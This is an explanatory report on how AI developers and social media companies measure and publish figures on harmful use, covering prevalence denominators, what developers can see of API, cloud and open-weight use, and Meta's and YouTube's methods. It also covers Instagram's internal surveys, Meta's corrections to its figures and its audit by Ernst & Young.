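# Monitoring how foundation models are used after release: aggregate usage reports and what they show about harm

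## What are usage transparency reports, and why do people want them?

A usage transparency report is a document that an AI company publishes regularly to describe how people use its foundation models and how it polices that use. Foundation models are large AI models trained on broad data that can be put to many uses. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on them. The companies that build these models (here OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) are called developers, and they usually run the main products as well.

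Such reports are needed because foundation models can be used for so many things. Balayn, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use* that older predictive systems did the one task they were built for, so their use was obvious. A loan-scoring program only scores loan applications, but a person can ask a chatbot for a recipe, a diagnosis, malicious code or comfort, and nobody can work out from the model alone how often each of these happens. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that foundation models could in theory serve almost every domain, but in practice people will use them far more in some than in others, and policymakers need data on that pattern to find out where AI causes harm.

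Usage data are the records of what people ask a model and what it answers, with details such as the time, the product and the account. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, a study by Pratt and Tanjaya for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, also counts as usage information the breakdown of use by country, economic sector and purpose, the total time people spend chatting, and the applications that other companies have built on a model. Developers seldom publish the records, which contain medical worries, business secrets and other people's names. Instead they publish aggregates, which are totals, shares or group descriptions computed over many conversations without showing any single one.

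The term "transparency report" comes from internet and telecommunications companies. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a recurring public report that gathers in one place information on how people use a platform and how the company governs it, for instance by enforcing its rules. "Usage report" is a broader term for any published account of how people use a developer's models, including a single research paper or blog post. A company that publishes only once can choose when to publish and which figures to include, but if it publishes regularly, readers can follow a figure over time and will notice if it disappears.

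### Prevalence and its denominator

Readers of these reports most often want to know prevalence, the share of all views, messages, conversations or users that fall in some harmful or risky category. Prevalence is the number of cases divided by a total, and most of the difficulty is in choosing that total, the denominator.

By July 2025 the consumer version of ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week, according to the company figures collected in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Suppose that in one such week a million people each sent a single message asking for help with a scam. Those people would be 1 in 700 users, or about 0.14%, but their messages would be 1 in 18,000, or about 0.006%. The first percentage is about 26 times the second because the average user sent about 26 messages. The same problem may therefore seem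 negligible to a reader who sees only "0.006%" and overwhelming to one who sees only "a million people". The cases and the total must also cover the same group of users. The July 2025 totals cover the Free, Plus and Pro plans, so a count of scam requests that included business customers should not be divided by those totals.

### Who can see what people do

How much a developer can count depends on the route by which people reach its model.

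When people use a consumer chat service, the developer runs the service and holds the conversations. OpenAI lets a limited number of authorised staff and contractors read ChatGPT content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. OpenAI may keep even "temporary" chats, which do not appear in a user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

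Many people use a foundation model without visiting the developer's own product. A software company can connect its tutoring app or customer service bot to the model through a programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of this traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and the logs may contain prompts and answers. Approved customers can have their content left out, but they then become responsible for ensuring that their users follow OpenAI's rules. In August 2026, OpenAI announced a further arrangement for these customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Automated systems look for patterns of misuse across many requests, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert. It can count the alerts, but unless the customer chooses to share the conversations, its staff cannot read them to check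 whether the alerts were right. App makers know more about their own users, but Pratt and Tanjaya note that privacy restrictions and worries about competitors may keep them from sharing this information.

Business products let employers see more of how their staff use a model. According to OpenAI, organisations that buy ChatGPT Enterprise decide how long their data is kept and who has access internally. TechRadar's *OpenAI is giving businesses more control over ChatGPT Enterprise* reports that these organisations can also obtain a time-stamped record of their staff's conversations and uploaded files for auditing.

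Other businesses rent models through a cloud company, and the contract determines who can see their prompts and the model's answers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several developers' models through a service named Bedrock. AWS's *Data protection* states that developers generally have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports an exception in June 2026, when customers who wanted Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 had to agree to send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. Businesses with sensitive data objected, and by September Anthropic was backing away from the requirement, according to *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026). Under the later terms in AWS's *Amazon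 Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores the traffic to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and does not share it with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Covered Models* policy still requires at least 30 days' retention by default for its strongest models on every platform, though eligible businesses can get a temporary exemption. A developer's usage totals may therefore leave out whole groups of customers, and the groups left out may change from year to year.

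The last route bypasses the developer altogether. A model's weights are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Some developers publish theirs. People can then download, modify and use the model on their own computers, and the developer cannot recall it, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. Nor can anyone monitor such models centrally, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Its example is gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model downloaded more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Download counts don't measure use, because one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers, and many may serve nobody. As a partial remedy, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* suggests that sites hosting models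 periodically publish download counts, and that companies running models for others publish counts of queries or users.

A company that can read its users' conversations may also fail to measure the harm in them. OpenAI could read ChatGPT conversations, but for a time its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, the company did not see how widespread disturbing conversations were, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

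### Risky use, violation and harm

Published figures on misuse can refer to quite different things, as the following request illustrates. A user asks a chatbot to write a text message that appears to come from a bank. The message should warn the customer that her account is locked and ask her to confirm her password.

This is a risky use, meaning one that might lead to harm. The user may be a thief, a security trainer at the bank who is preparing a drill for the staff, or a novelist. A classifier (a program, today often a language model, that sorts conversations into categories) receives the same words in each case.

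The request becomes a policy violation when it breaks the developer's rules. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit scams (*Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, 2025). If the user adds that he has bought a list of pensioners' phone numbers, he has broken the rule, whether or not he ever sends the message. OpenAI finds such cases by running automated detection systems over user content and behaviour, then assessing the accounts or conversations they flag (*Our commitment to community safety*). The number of violations depends partly on the company's rules, so it can change even when users' behaviour doesn't.

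When a pensioner receives a phishing message written by a chatbot, types in her password and loses her savings, the harm occurs on her phone and in her bank account, outside the developer's records. Her bank and the police may learn of the loss without finding out that a chatbot wrote the message.

Violations and harm can also occur separately. A thief who writes the scam message but never sends it has committed a violation without harming anyone. If the trainer's innocent drill leaks and a thief copies it, people may be harmed even though the trainer's request violated no policy. So the number of scam requests can differ from the number of scammers, and neither number measures how many victims there were.

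### How a usage report differs from other AI documents

Developers already publish a lot about their models, but most of it is not about how people use them. A model card, for example, is a document that describes how a model works, what it is for and how it performed in tests. For the bank message, a card might include the developer's ban on fraud and how often the model refused to help with fraud in tests. Balayn and colleagues observe that such technical documents can give clues about potential use, because they describe the capabilities and applications developers have in mind, but do not focus on what people actually do.

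A pre-release test measures how a model behaves when testers give it chosen prompts. It gives a rate per attempt, but not how many attempts people will make in the real world. Suppose one model writes the bank message one time in ten and a safer one does so one time in a hundred. If thieves use the safer model twenty times as often, it will produce twice as many scam messages. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, have a related weakness. Balayn and colleagues argue that when real uses differ greatly from the tested ones, the scores are a poor guide to how well the model will do in practice or what harms may follow.

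An incident report describes something that actually happened. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence Report of September 2026 collects such cases. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) cites one of them, a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Case studies like this are far more specific than any percentage, and they help governments and other developers recognise similar threats. But a reader cannot tell from one case whether it was one of five or one of five thousand.

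### The case for publishing

In June 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute released *Generative AI companies must publish transparency reports*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Much later work takes up its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor began by asking how many people had used chatbots to diagnose themselves or to get legal or financial advice, and how often the answers were wrong. They also asked how many people were trying to make disinformation or child abuse images, and how often they got past the filters. They had no answer to any of these questions, and concluded that people were arguing about AI's harms in a "data vacuum".

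Their remedy was for AI companies to do what social media companies already did and publish regular figures on harmful content. For each category of harmful output, they wanted a company to:

- define the category and explain how it detects such content;
- report how often people encountered it in the period;
- describe how it enforces its rules, where the output resulted from a violation, and analyse how well that works;
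- describe its other safeguards, such as safety filters, and analyse how well those work.

They thought chatbots needed these reports more than social media did, because conversations with a chatbot are private, while much of what people post on social media is public and researchers can study some of it without the company's help. They thought reports were most important for general-purpose products such as ChatGPT and for products in high-risk settings such as medicine, finance, law and hiring.

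Narayanan and Kapoor wanted the reports to cover three kinds of harm. People may use a model to hurt others, for instance by making fake sexual images of them. They may rely on it too much, for instance by asking about their state's divorce laws without realising that the answer is unreliable. Or the model may produce something objectionable that nobody requested, such as a false accusation against a real person. A company that counted only violations of its rules would miss most of the second and third kinds, because those users have not broken any.

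The researchers conceded that analysing every conversation would cost too much, but argued that a report needs only frequencies, which a small sample can provide. That is true for common categories, but rare harms need much bigger samples or some way of searching for them. If a harm turns up in one conversation in ten thousand, a random sample of a thousand will contain no case of it about nine times in ten. The researchers expected software to do most of the sorting and people to do the rest. For example, a program can pick out the conversations about medicine, but an expert has to judge whether the advice was wrong. They accepted that experts and good coverage of the world's languages would cost money, and considered the expense justified.

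They also expected companies to resist for less technical reasons. The figures might embarrass a company or expose it to lawsuits. They replied that outsiders want the figures precisely to judge how well the company is doing. The figures might also help competitors, which they thought would be good for consumers because the market is so concentrated. They thought reporting was infeasible for models that people run on their own devices, but they expected most users to prefer cloud versions and wanted the companies running those services to report instead.

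The proposed reports would mostly count harmful outputs, which do not always lead to harm. A company could report how often its chatbot gave wrong answers about divorce law without knowing how many people acted on them. The reports would still provide evidence of what happens in real use, which Narayanan and Kapoor thought laboratory tests could not provide. Researchers could use this evidence to choose the safeguards most worth developing, and regulators could use it to hold companies to their own policies.

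The two authors wanted lawmakers to compel companies that would not publish voluntarily. They noted that the European Union's draft AI Act had about a dozen transparency measures for foundation models, none of them on usage. Both later worked with Bommasani and colleagues on a detailed design for such reports. Three years after the essay, there was still demand for public reporting. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly have companies disclose information privately. The organisation argues that private disclosure cannot earn the trust, or enable the accountability, that published figures can.

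## How do social media companies measure harmful content?

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube both estimate how often people see material that breaks their rules. Their reports grew out of older reports in which companies counted what governments asked them to hand over or take down.

### From government requests to rule enforcement

In April 2010 Google released an online tool that showed how many requests government agencies had made for users' data or for the removal of content. In its announcement, *greater transparency around government* (2010), Google described most of these requests as legitimate but said data on them had not been widely available. It expected openness to reduce censorship. The first figures covered the second half of 2009, when US authorities made 3,580 requests for data and 123 for removals, according to The Next Web's *Google Launches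 'Government Request Tool' To Show Censorship Requests* (2010).

LinkedIn, Microsoft and Twitter soon published their own reports. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how the agency spied on communications. Many more companies then began to report, including Facebook, Apple and Yahoo. The digital rights group Access Now counted 6 reporting companies in 2012 and more than 60 in 2015, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

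Also in 2015, the online marketplace Etsy became the first platform to report on how it enforced its own rules. YouTube followed in 2018. These reports are harder to produce than the older reports on government requests. A company can simply count the requests it receives, but it has to find the posts that break its rules, and the number it finds depends on how well it searches.

Companies published this information voluntarily at first. The European Union's Digital Services Act now requires reports twice a year from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Meta used to publish its enforcement figures every quarter but switched to every six months in 2026 to match the EU requirement, as it explained in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025).

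### The main metrics

Meta's *Sharing results* lists five metrics for enforcement, and the company added precision in December 2025.

| Metric | What Meta calculates | What a reader can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Content actioned | Number of posts, photos, videos or comments that Meta acted against for breaking a rule | How much enforcement took place |
| Proactive rate | Share of that content that Meta found before anyone reported it | How far the company relies on users' reports |
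| Appealed content | Number of actioned pieces that people appealed | How often people dispute a decision |
| Restored content | Number of actioned pieces that Meta later put back | How often the company reverses a decision |
| Precision | Share of actioned content that really broke a rule | How often enforcement was correct |
| Prevalence | Share of all views that were views of violating content | How often people see violations |

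In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child sexual exploitation content worldwide and found more than 97% of them before anyone reported them, according to The New Indian Express' *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (2026). These figures do not measure how much such content Meta missed, or whether the amount on its services was rising or falling.

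The proactive rate, the share of removed content that a company found itself rather than through user reports, is particularly easy to misread. Facebook's rate for hate speech was 23.6% when it began reporting the figure and later passed 97%, according to Rosen, in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. The rate covers only the content Facebook removed, so it doesn't mean that Facebook caught 97% of all hate speech. If a company removes 100 posts and found 97 of them itself, its proactive rate is 97% whether it missed ten other posts or ten thousand. Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, acknowledged this limitation.

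Appeals and restorations give some idea of the opposite error, the removal of content that broke no rule. Many people never appeal, so these counts understate the mistakes. Meta also estimates precision, the share of the content it acted on that did break its rules, by having reviewers recheck a sample, according to Meta's *Precision*. The first results, for the third quarter of 2025, were just over 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram.

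Meta also reported the same mistakes as a share of all content. Roughly one removal in ten was a mistake, but Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in that quarter, so wrongful removals came to less than 0.1% of everything produced. Someone whose post was removed will care more about the share of removals that were mistakes.

### How Meta estimates prevalence

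Prevalence is the only one of the six metrics that covers violating content the company has not found. The method in Meta's *Prevalence* is based on views. Meta records a view when a post appears on someone's screen. A post with several photos counts as one view, and if the person clicks on a photo to enlarge it, Meta records a view of that photo.

Meta then takes a sample of all the views in the period. Reviewers label the post behind each sampled view as violating or not. They judge the whole post, even if the viewer scrolled past before reaching the offending part. Because reviewers make mistakes, Meta may give the same post to two of them and, if they disagree, ask a third to decide.

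The result depends heavily on this labelling. In the last quarter of 2025, the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributed the increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work, so people may have been seeing no more nudity than before.

After the content is labeled, Meta estimates the number of views of violating content and divides it by the estimated total number of views. A prevalence of 0.20% means that 20 of every 10,000 views were of content that broke the relevant rule.

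Violations are rare, so for some types Meta samples more views from the places where it expects to find them. For instance, if people see more violations in Groups than in the main Feed, Meta is more likely to select a view in Groups. Reviewers then find more violations for the same amount of work, which makes the estimate more precise. Meta has to give each of the views it oversamples less weight in the calculation, or the estimate would be too high.

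A different sample would give a slightly different answer, so Meta publishes a range, such as 0.18–0.20%. It calculates the range so that, if it repeated the exercise 100 times with new samples, about 95 of the ranges would contain the true figure. The range accounts for random variation between samples but not for reviewers who consistently misread a rule, which is why the Instagram figure could move well outside its earlier range when the reviewers' training changed.

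For the rarest violations, even a large sample contains too few cases to give a useful range, so Meta reports only an upper limit. In Meta's example, a limit of 0.04% for terrorist propaganda means that no more than 4 in 10,000 views were of such content. The true figure could be 3 in 10,000 or 3 in 10 million. Meta warns that these limits can shift by a few hundredths of a percentage point between reports without a real change in what people see.

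### Why views and not posts?

Suppose ten posts break a rule, and a million people see one of them but nobody sees the other nine. Removing those nine would cut the number of violating posts by 90% without protecting anyone. This worry is realistic, because 64.7% of the videos that YouTube removed in the last quarter of 2019 had never been viewed, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

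Facebook has compared its approach to air quality monitoring, in which regulators measure the concentration of a pollutant in the air people breathe. Because the company samples views, a post that a million people saw is a million times as likely to appear in the sample as a post that one person saw. The estimate includes views of violating posts that Facebook found too late, had not yet reviewed, wrongly left up, or never noticed. The estimate also reflects the effect of measures milder than removal. Facebook shows some posts to fewer people when it suspects hate speech but is not sure enough to delete them, and Rosen argued that a count of removals would miss the benefit.

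These measures assume, as Meta states, that the impact of violating content is proportional to how often people view it. That is reasonable for a gory video that turns up in strangers' feeds, but less convincing for a threat, which may do most of its harm when the one person it targets reads it, even if nobody else does.

Meta measures fake accounts differently. It estimates the share of monthly active Facebook accounts that are fake, because it assumes the harm grows with the number of such accounts even if people never come across them. The choice of denominator thus depends on a judgment about how a particular harm comes about.

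### Meta's recent figures

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first half of 2026. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories, with two exceptions. Adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credited the drop to large language models, which it had started using to catch violations that its older systems missed. Over the same period, violent and graphic content rose from 0.15–0.16% to 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook and from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% on Instagram, which Meta attributed to world events. Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the period.

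The rise in violent content on Facebook looks smaller over a longer period. Its prevalence was 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter of 2025, before Meta adjusted its detection technology, so by mid-2026 it had roughly returned to its level of a year earlier. The figures for the two halves of the year may also not be comparable. In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence, as well as in enforcement. If the tools label some posts differently from human reviewers, part of any change in the figures could come from the new way of measuring.

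The company has used its older series of figures on hate speech to defend itself. In 2021, after leaked documents led to reports that Facebook's technology was failing, Rosen replied that hate speech made up about 0.05% of views and that this share had fallen by almost half in nine months. He attributed much of the drop to better AI systems.

### YouTube's violative view rate

YouTube's equivalent of prevalence is the violative view rate, the estimated percentage of views that go to videos breaking its rules, excluding spam. The company began tracking it internally in 2017 and publishing it in 2021. Its reasoning resembles Meta's. *Building greater transparency and accountability with the Violative View Rate* compares a video that stays up for more than a day but gets 100 views with one that reaches thousands of people in the few hours before its removal. Measuring how quickly YouTube removes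 videos would make the first look worse, even though fewer people saw it.

*YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021) describes how YouTube samples views. A classifier scores videos from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the video is more likely to break a rule. YouTube uses the scores to sort views into four risk groups, with a fifth for views of videos that have no score, such as new uploads. It then samples views from every group, about 4,000 a day in total, and trained reviewers judge the videos.

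The riskier groups make up a larger share of the reviewers' sample than of all views. Barnett illustrated this with invented figures resembling YouTube's real ones. The lowest-risk group had 80% of views but made up about half of the sample, while the highest-risk group had 1% of views and made up about 6% of the sample. YouTube adjusts the split every day based on what reviewers found in the previous 90 days.

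The classifier only affects how likely a video is to be reviewed. Human reviewers decide whether the video breaks the rules, and they also check videos that the classifier rates as safe. A poor classifier would therefore make the estimate less precise, but would not by itself bias it upward or downward.

Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, judged the method sound in an assessment that Google commissioned and paid for. He interviewed staff and read internal descriptions of the method, but he did not have the underlying data or code, and he did not evaluate the reviewers' decisions. His endorsement therefore applies to the sampling design more than to the published numbers.

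According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube's violative view rate fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.16–0.18% three years later, and to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024. YouTube attributed much of the early decline to machine learning. The company publishes the percentage but not the number of violating views, which could be very large on a service with so many viewers. When it introduced the metric, it declined to disclose how often people had watched violating videos before their removal, the NZ Herald reported.

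Rule changes also affect the violative view rate, and changes in how views are counted could too. The rate rose slightly when YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling in early 2025. Combs (2026) reported in *YouTube to change how it counts video views* that YouTube would count views differently from 24 August 2026 and that many creators might see their totals go up. If YouTube uses the new count for the violative view rate, the rate will change unless views of violating videos grow in the same proportion as other views.

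The two companies' percentages can't be used to rank them. Facebook's 0.07–0.08% in mid-2026 covers only nudity, while YouTube's 0.08–0.09% in late 2024 covers every type of violation except spam. The companies also count views differently. Meta counts a view when a post appears on a screen, even if the person scrolls straight past it, whereas YouTube counts one only when someone starts watching.

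### Private chats have no audience to count

Meta's prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, but exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. A chatbot developer that excluded private conversations would have almost nothing left to measure, because nearly all chatbot use is private conversation between one person and a model.

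Meta counts views because one post may reach nobody and another may reach millions. A chatbot's answer usually has one reader, so counting views would add little to counting answers. The developer has to choose between counting messages, conversations and users, and each choice depends on a different assumption about harm. Counting messages gives one person who writes 500 messages about suicide the same weight as 500 people who write one each, while counting users gives that person the same weight as someone who raised the subject once.

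A chatbot's output sometimes reaches a large audience that doesn't appear in the developer's records. If a scammer posts a chatbot's scam message publicly on Facebook, Meta can count every view, but the chatbot's developer only has a record of giving one answer to one user.

The proactive rate would also lose its meaning. On social media, other people see harmful posts and can report them. In a private chat, only the user can report a harmful response, and a scammer who asked for a scam message has no reason to report it. A developer could therefore publish a proactive rate close to 100% while finding hardly any of the scams on its service.

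Sampling and labelling would still work in principle, but they would intrude more on users' privacy. Meta's reviewers judge posts that people chose to show to others. A developer that copied the method would have its staff read conversations that users expected nobody else to see, and most of those users would have done nothing wrong. If one conversation in a thousand broke the rules, reviewers reading a simple random sample would go through about 999 permitted conversations for every violation they found.

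## What did the social media figures fail to show?

Meta estimated that views of hate speech made up 0.02–0.03% of all views on Instagram in the last quarter of 2021. A few months earlier, about a quarter of the users who answered one of the company's surveys said they had seen hate on Instagram in the past week. Meta published the estimate, but the survey result came out through a whistleblower and a series of lawsuits.

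### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

The whistleblower was Arturo Béjar, an engineer who led Facebook's work on user safety from 2009 to 2015. He returned in 2019 as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team because his teenage daughter and her friends kept receiving unwanted sexual advances on social media. He described what he found in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee.

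Instagram's researchers called the survey BEEF, after their Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework, a list of problems drawn from user complaints and other feedback. They questioned a random sample of users, about 238,000 people according to the news site The Record, between 27 June and 8 July 2021. An internal slide deck by Meta (2024), which became public as a court exhibit, gives the wording of all 22 questions. One was "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" Respondents could answer that this had happened in the last seven days, longer ago, or not at all.

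Each person got five of the 22 questions, chosen at random. The system then picked one of the problems the person had experienced, and they got follow-up questions about where on Instagram it happened, how often, how they felt and what they did about it.

Among users of all ages, 30.3% said they had seen misinformation in the past week, 25.3% had witnessed hate, 11.9% had received unwanted sexual advances and 6.7% had seen self-harm. These totals appear in *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, a summary by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. Younger people generally reported more problems. Among girls aged 13 to 15, 27.4% had felt worse about themselves in the past week because of other people's posts, compared with 14.6% of boys that age.

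The slides also give a total that is easy to misread. In the past week, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of the five problems they were asked about, and CCDH presents this as a majority encountering some type of harm. But the full list of 22 problems included app crashes, too many adverts and too few people seeing one's posts, so the 51.6% includes anyone who reported only too many adverts. The total also understates how many people had at least one of the 22 problems, because nobody was asked about all of them.

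Fortune (2023) reported that Béjar emailed the results to Mark Zuckerberg and other senior leaders on 5 October 2021, the day another whistleblower, Frances Haugen, testified to Congress. He wrote that 51% of users had a negative experience each week, that 1% of those reported the content, and that 2% of the reports led to its removal. Out of a million users, 510,000 would have a negative experience in a given week, about 5,100 would report the content and about 100 would get it removed. Some of the drop between experiences and reports is unsurprising if the 51% comes from the same list of problems, because a user whose app crashes has no post to report. Still, the figures show why a company can't judge how its users are faring from the complaints it receives.

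### Why one user in four and one view in 4,000 can both be right

The table compares the survey with Instagram's prevalence figures for October to December 2021, from Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls*. The survey and the prevalence figures are about three months apart.

| Problem | Users who reported it in the past week (survey, summer 2021) | Share of views that broke Meta's rule (last quarter of 2021) |
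|---|---|---|
| Hate | 25.3% | 0.02–0.03% |
| Self-harm | 6.7% | At most 0.05% |
| Unwanted sexual advances | 11.9% | No figure |
| Misinformation | 30.3% | No figure |

Much of the difference comes from counting people over a week instead of single views. A prevalence of 0.025% means one view in 4,000. If hate speech were spread evenly over Instagram, someone who looked at 170 posts a day, or about 1,200 a week, would have roughly a one in four chance of seeing at least one hateful post during the week. The two figures for hate could therefore both be correct even if users and Meta's reviewers agreed about every post.

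The CCDH and Meta figures probably did not agree. According to CCDH, users who had seen hate said they saw it three to four times in the week on average. Across all users, that is nearly one encounter per person per week. If one view in 4,000 contained hate, the average user would have to view between 3,000 and 4,000 posts a week, or around 500 a day, to see it that often. Meta's enforcement metrics do not include the number of views per user, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the gap comes from the different units of measurement and how much from different ideas of what counts as hate.

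The survey asked whether people had seen anyone "discriminating against people" because of their religion, race or another part of their identity. Meta's reviewers ask whether a post breaks a written rule, which is often a narrower question. When Béjar ran Facebook's safety work, well over 90% of the problems people reported broke no rule. In half of the cases teenagers rated as most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. For example, a photo of a party can hurt a classmate who wasn't invited, but a reviewer would have no grounds to remove it.

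Meta's prevalence estimates also leave out anything that happens in private messages. Of the users who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said it happened there. Almost all of these advances (93.8%) came from strangers.

A second internal survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey, focused on experiences that break Meta's rules. A complaint by 33 states, quoted by Social Media Today, contrasts its results with Meta's statement that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views contained hate speech. In the survey, 19.3% of Instagram users and 17.6% of Facebook users said they had witnessed hate speech or discrimination. The gap remains large when the questions follow the rules more closely, although users still decided for themselves what they had seen.

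### Weaknesses of the survey

Béjar first told Meta's leaders that 24.4% of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. The research team later revised this to 13%. The lower figure is still shocking, as Béjar said, but the revision removed almost half of the original result, which shows how much these figures depend on how the answers are processed. His first figure for bullying, 21.8% of the same age group, also looks too high, because the later slides report 14.4% for boys and 8.6% for girls.

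The survey's wording was broad enough to count people as targets of bullying if someone had threatened them or had "insulted or disrespected" them. People may misremember whether something happened six days ago or ten, and those with a grievance may be more willing to answer. Nobody checked the posts that respondents had in mind.

Another problem is that the rates for each age group may be too low. The researchers know the age of only 67.5% of respondents, because age was the last question and many people quit before reaching it. Those who reported a problem had to answer a series of follow-up questions first, which gave them more chances to quit, so they may be more likely to be missing from these rates.

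Surveys also measure how many people experienced bad behaviour, which is different from how much of it occurred. One man who sends sexual messages to a thousand girls can produce a thousand "yes" answers, the same number as a thousand men who send one message each.

However, unlike published prevalence figures, the survey had a comparison group. Instagram had withheld its recent safety and usability changes from some users, and the researchers asked both groups many of the questions. Users who had the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting, and more likely to worry about their data. The slides report no other significant differences. A comparison like this can show whether a company's work made a difference, whereas a fall in prevalence may have many causes.

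### Meta's defence

Béjar accused Meta of answering every report of harm by talking about prevalence, a measure he considered far too narrow. Tennessee similarly alleged in court that the enforcement reports created a "façade" of safety by advertising low prevalence.

Meta had and used both kinds of figure. The dispute was about what it told the public. Instagram's researchers designed BEEF to cover causes of bad experiences that a survey of rule-breaking would miss, and they planned to present the findings to the teams responsible for each problem. A company uses prevalence to measure how well it enforces its rules and a survey to learn how users feel.

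When the states' case went to trial in August 2026, Meta's lawyer argued that the company knew of the risks to teenagers, tried to address them and did not deceive anyone about them, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Under cross-examination, Béjar agreed that nobody had solved the problems he worked on. Meta settled with 52 attorneys general within days, without admitting wrongdoing, so the jury never decided whether the published figures were misleading.

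A New Mexico jury had gone further in March, deciding that Meta had knowingly damaged children's mental health and had hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its services (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). After a judge imposed a further penalty and ordered new safeguards in August, Meta said it would appeal.

Béjar wants the law to require platforms to ask a representative sample of teenagers every quarter whether they have received unwanted sexual advances or been insulted, threatened or excluded in the last seven days. Platforms would publish the results by age and by the part of the service where the problem occurred. He also wants companies to be penalized if fewer than 90% of teenagers say that they know what to do when something bad happens and that doing it helps. He bases these proposals on his time at Meta,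 where he saw that managers worked on whatever the company measured. But a company facing a penalty would have an incentive to word its questions narrowly, so the regulator would need to set the wording.

### How a change of definition moves a figure

The published figures can change for reasons unrelated to what people see or do. Meta publicly lists such cases in *Corrections and adjustments*.

In late 2020 the company stopped classifying "cruel and insensitive" content as hate speech and recalculated its enforcement figures for the previous three quarters to match. As a result, fewer of the posts it had already removed counted as hate speech.

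Meta twice changed how it calculated the proactive rate, the share of removed content that it found before users reported it, within a year. Meta used to count a post as found proactively if its systems had flagged the post first, even when a user reported it before Meta acted. From the last quarter of 2022 it counted such posts as user-reported, which made little difference. Then, in the third quarter of 2023, it stopped treating every comment under a reported post as reported too. The rate rose for several types of violation, and a reader who saw only the new percentages might have thought Meta's detection had improved.

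New laws can also change the figures. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let users appeal for six months after a decision. Meta changed how it counts fake accounts to fit that period, and says this change caused the increase in removals between the first and second quarters of 2023.

Other entries are plain errors. Meta first reported that violent and graphic content made up 0.05–0.06% of Facebook views in the third quarter of 2020, then raised the figure to about 0.07%. For Instagram, it raised the number of pieces of violent content it had acted on in the first quarter of 2020 from 2.3 million to 2.8 million.

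Facebook miscounted some of the content it removed. When it removes a post containing a single photo, it wants to record one piece of content, not two. In *Information quality processes for Community Standards Violations metrics*, Plumb (2019), then Facebook's head of policy analysis, explained that the logging system had trouble with several actions that took place within a few milliseconds. This distorted the figures on removals, appeals and restorations for three quarters before Facebook noticed. A separate fault left out some removed posts with links that nobody had tried to view within a week, and Facebook could not work out how many.

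Meta deserves credit for publishing this list of corrections, since a company that announces none may have made just as many mistakes. But anyone comparing figures across several years needs to read the list too, and most people who quote the figures probably don't.

### What Ernst & Young checked

In May 2022 the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) gave its opinion on Meta's enforcement report for the last quarter of 2021, which contains the prevalence figures in the table above. EY examined whether Meta had suitable internal controls over the process and had calculated the metrics according to its own criteria. It concluded that Meta's statements on both were fair "in all material respects".

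Meta's controls include limits on who can change the measurement systems and checks that different systems hold the same data. Meta also computes each metric at least twice, by separate routes, and investigates any deviation above 0.1% before publication. Checks like these should catch the kind of logging fault that Plumb described.

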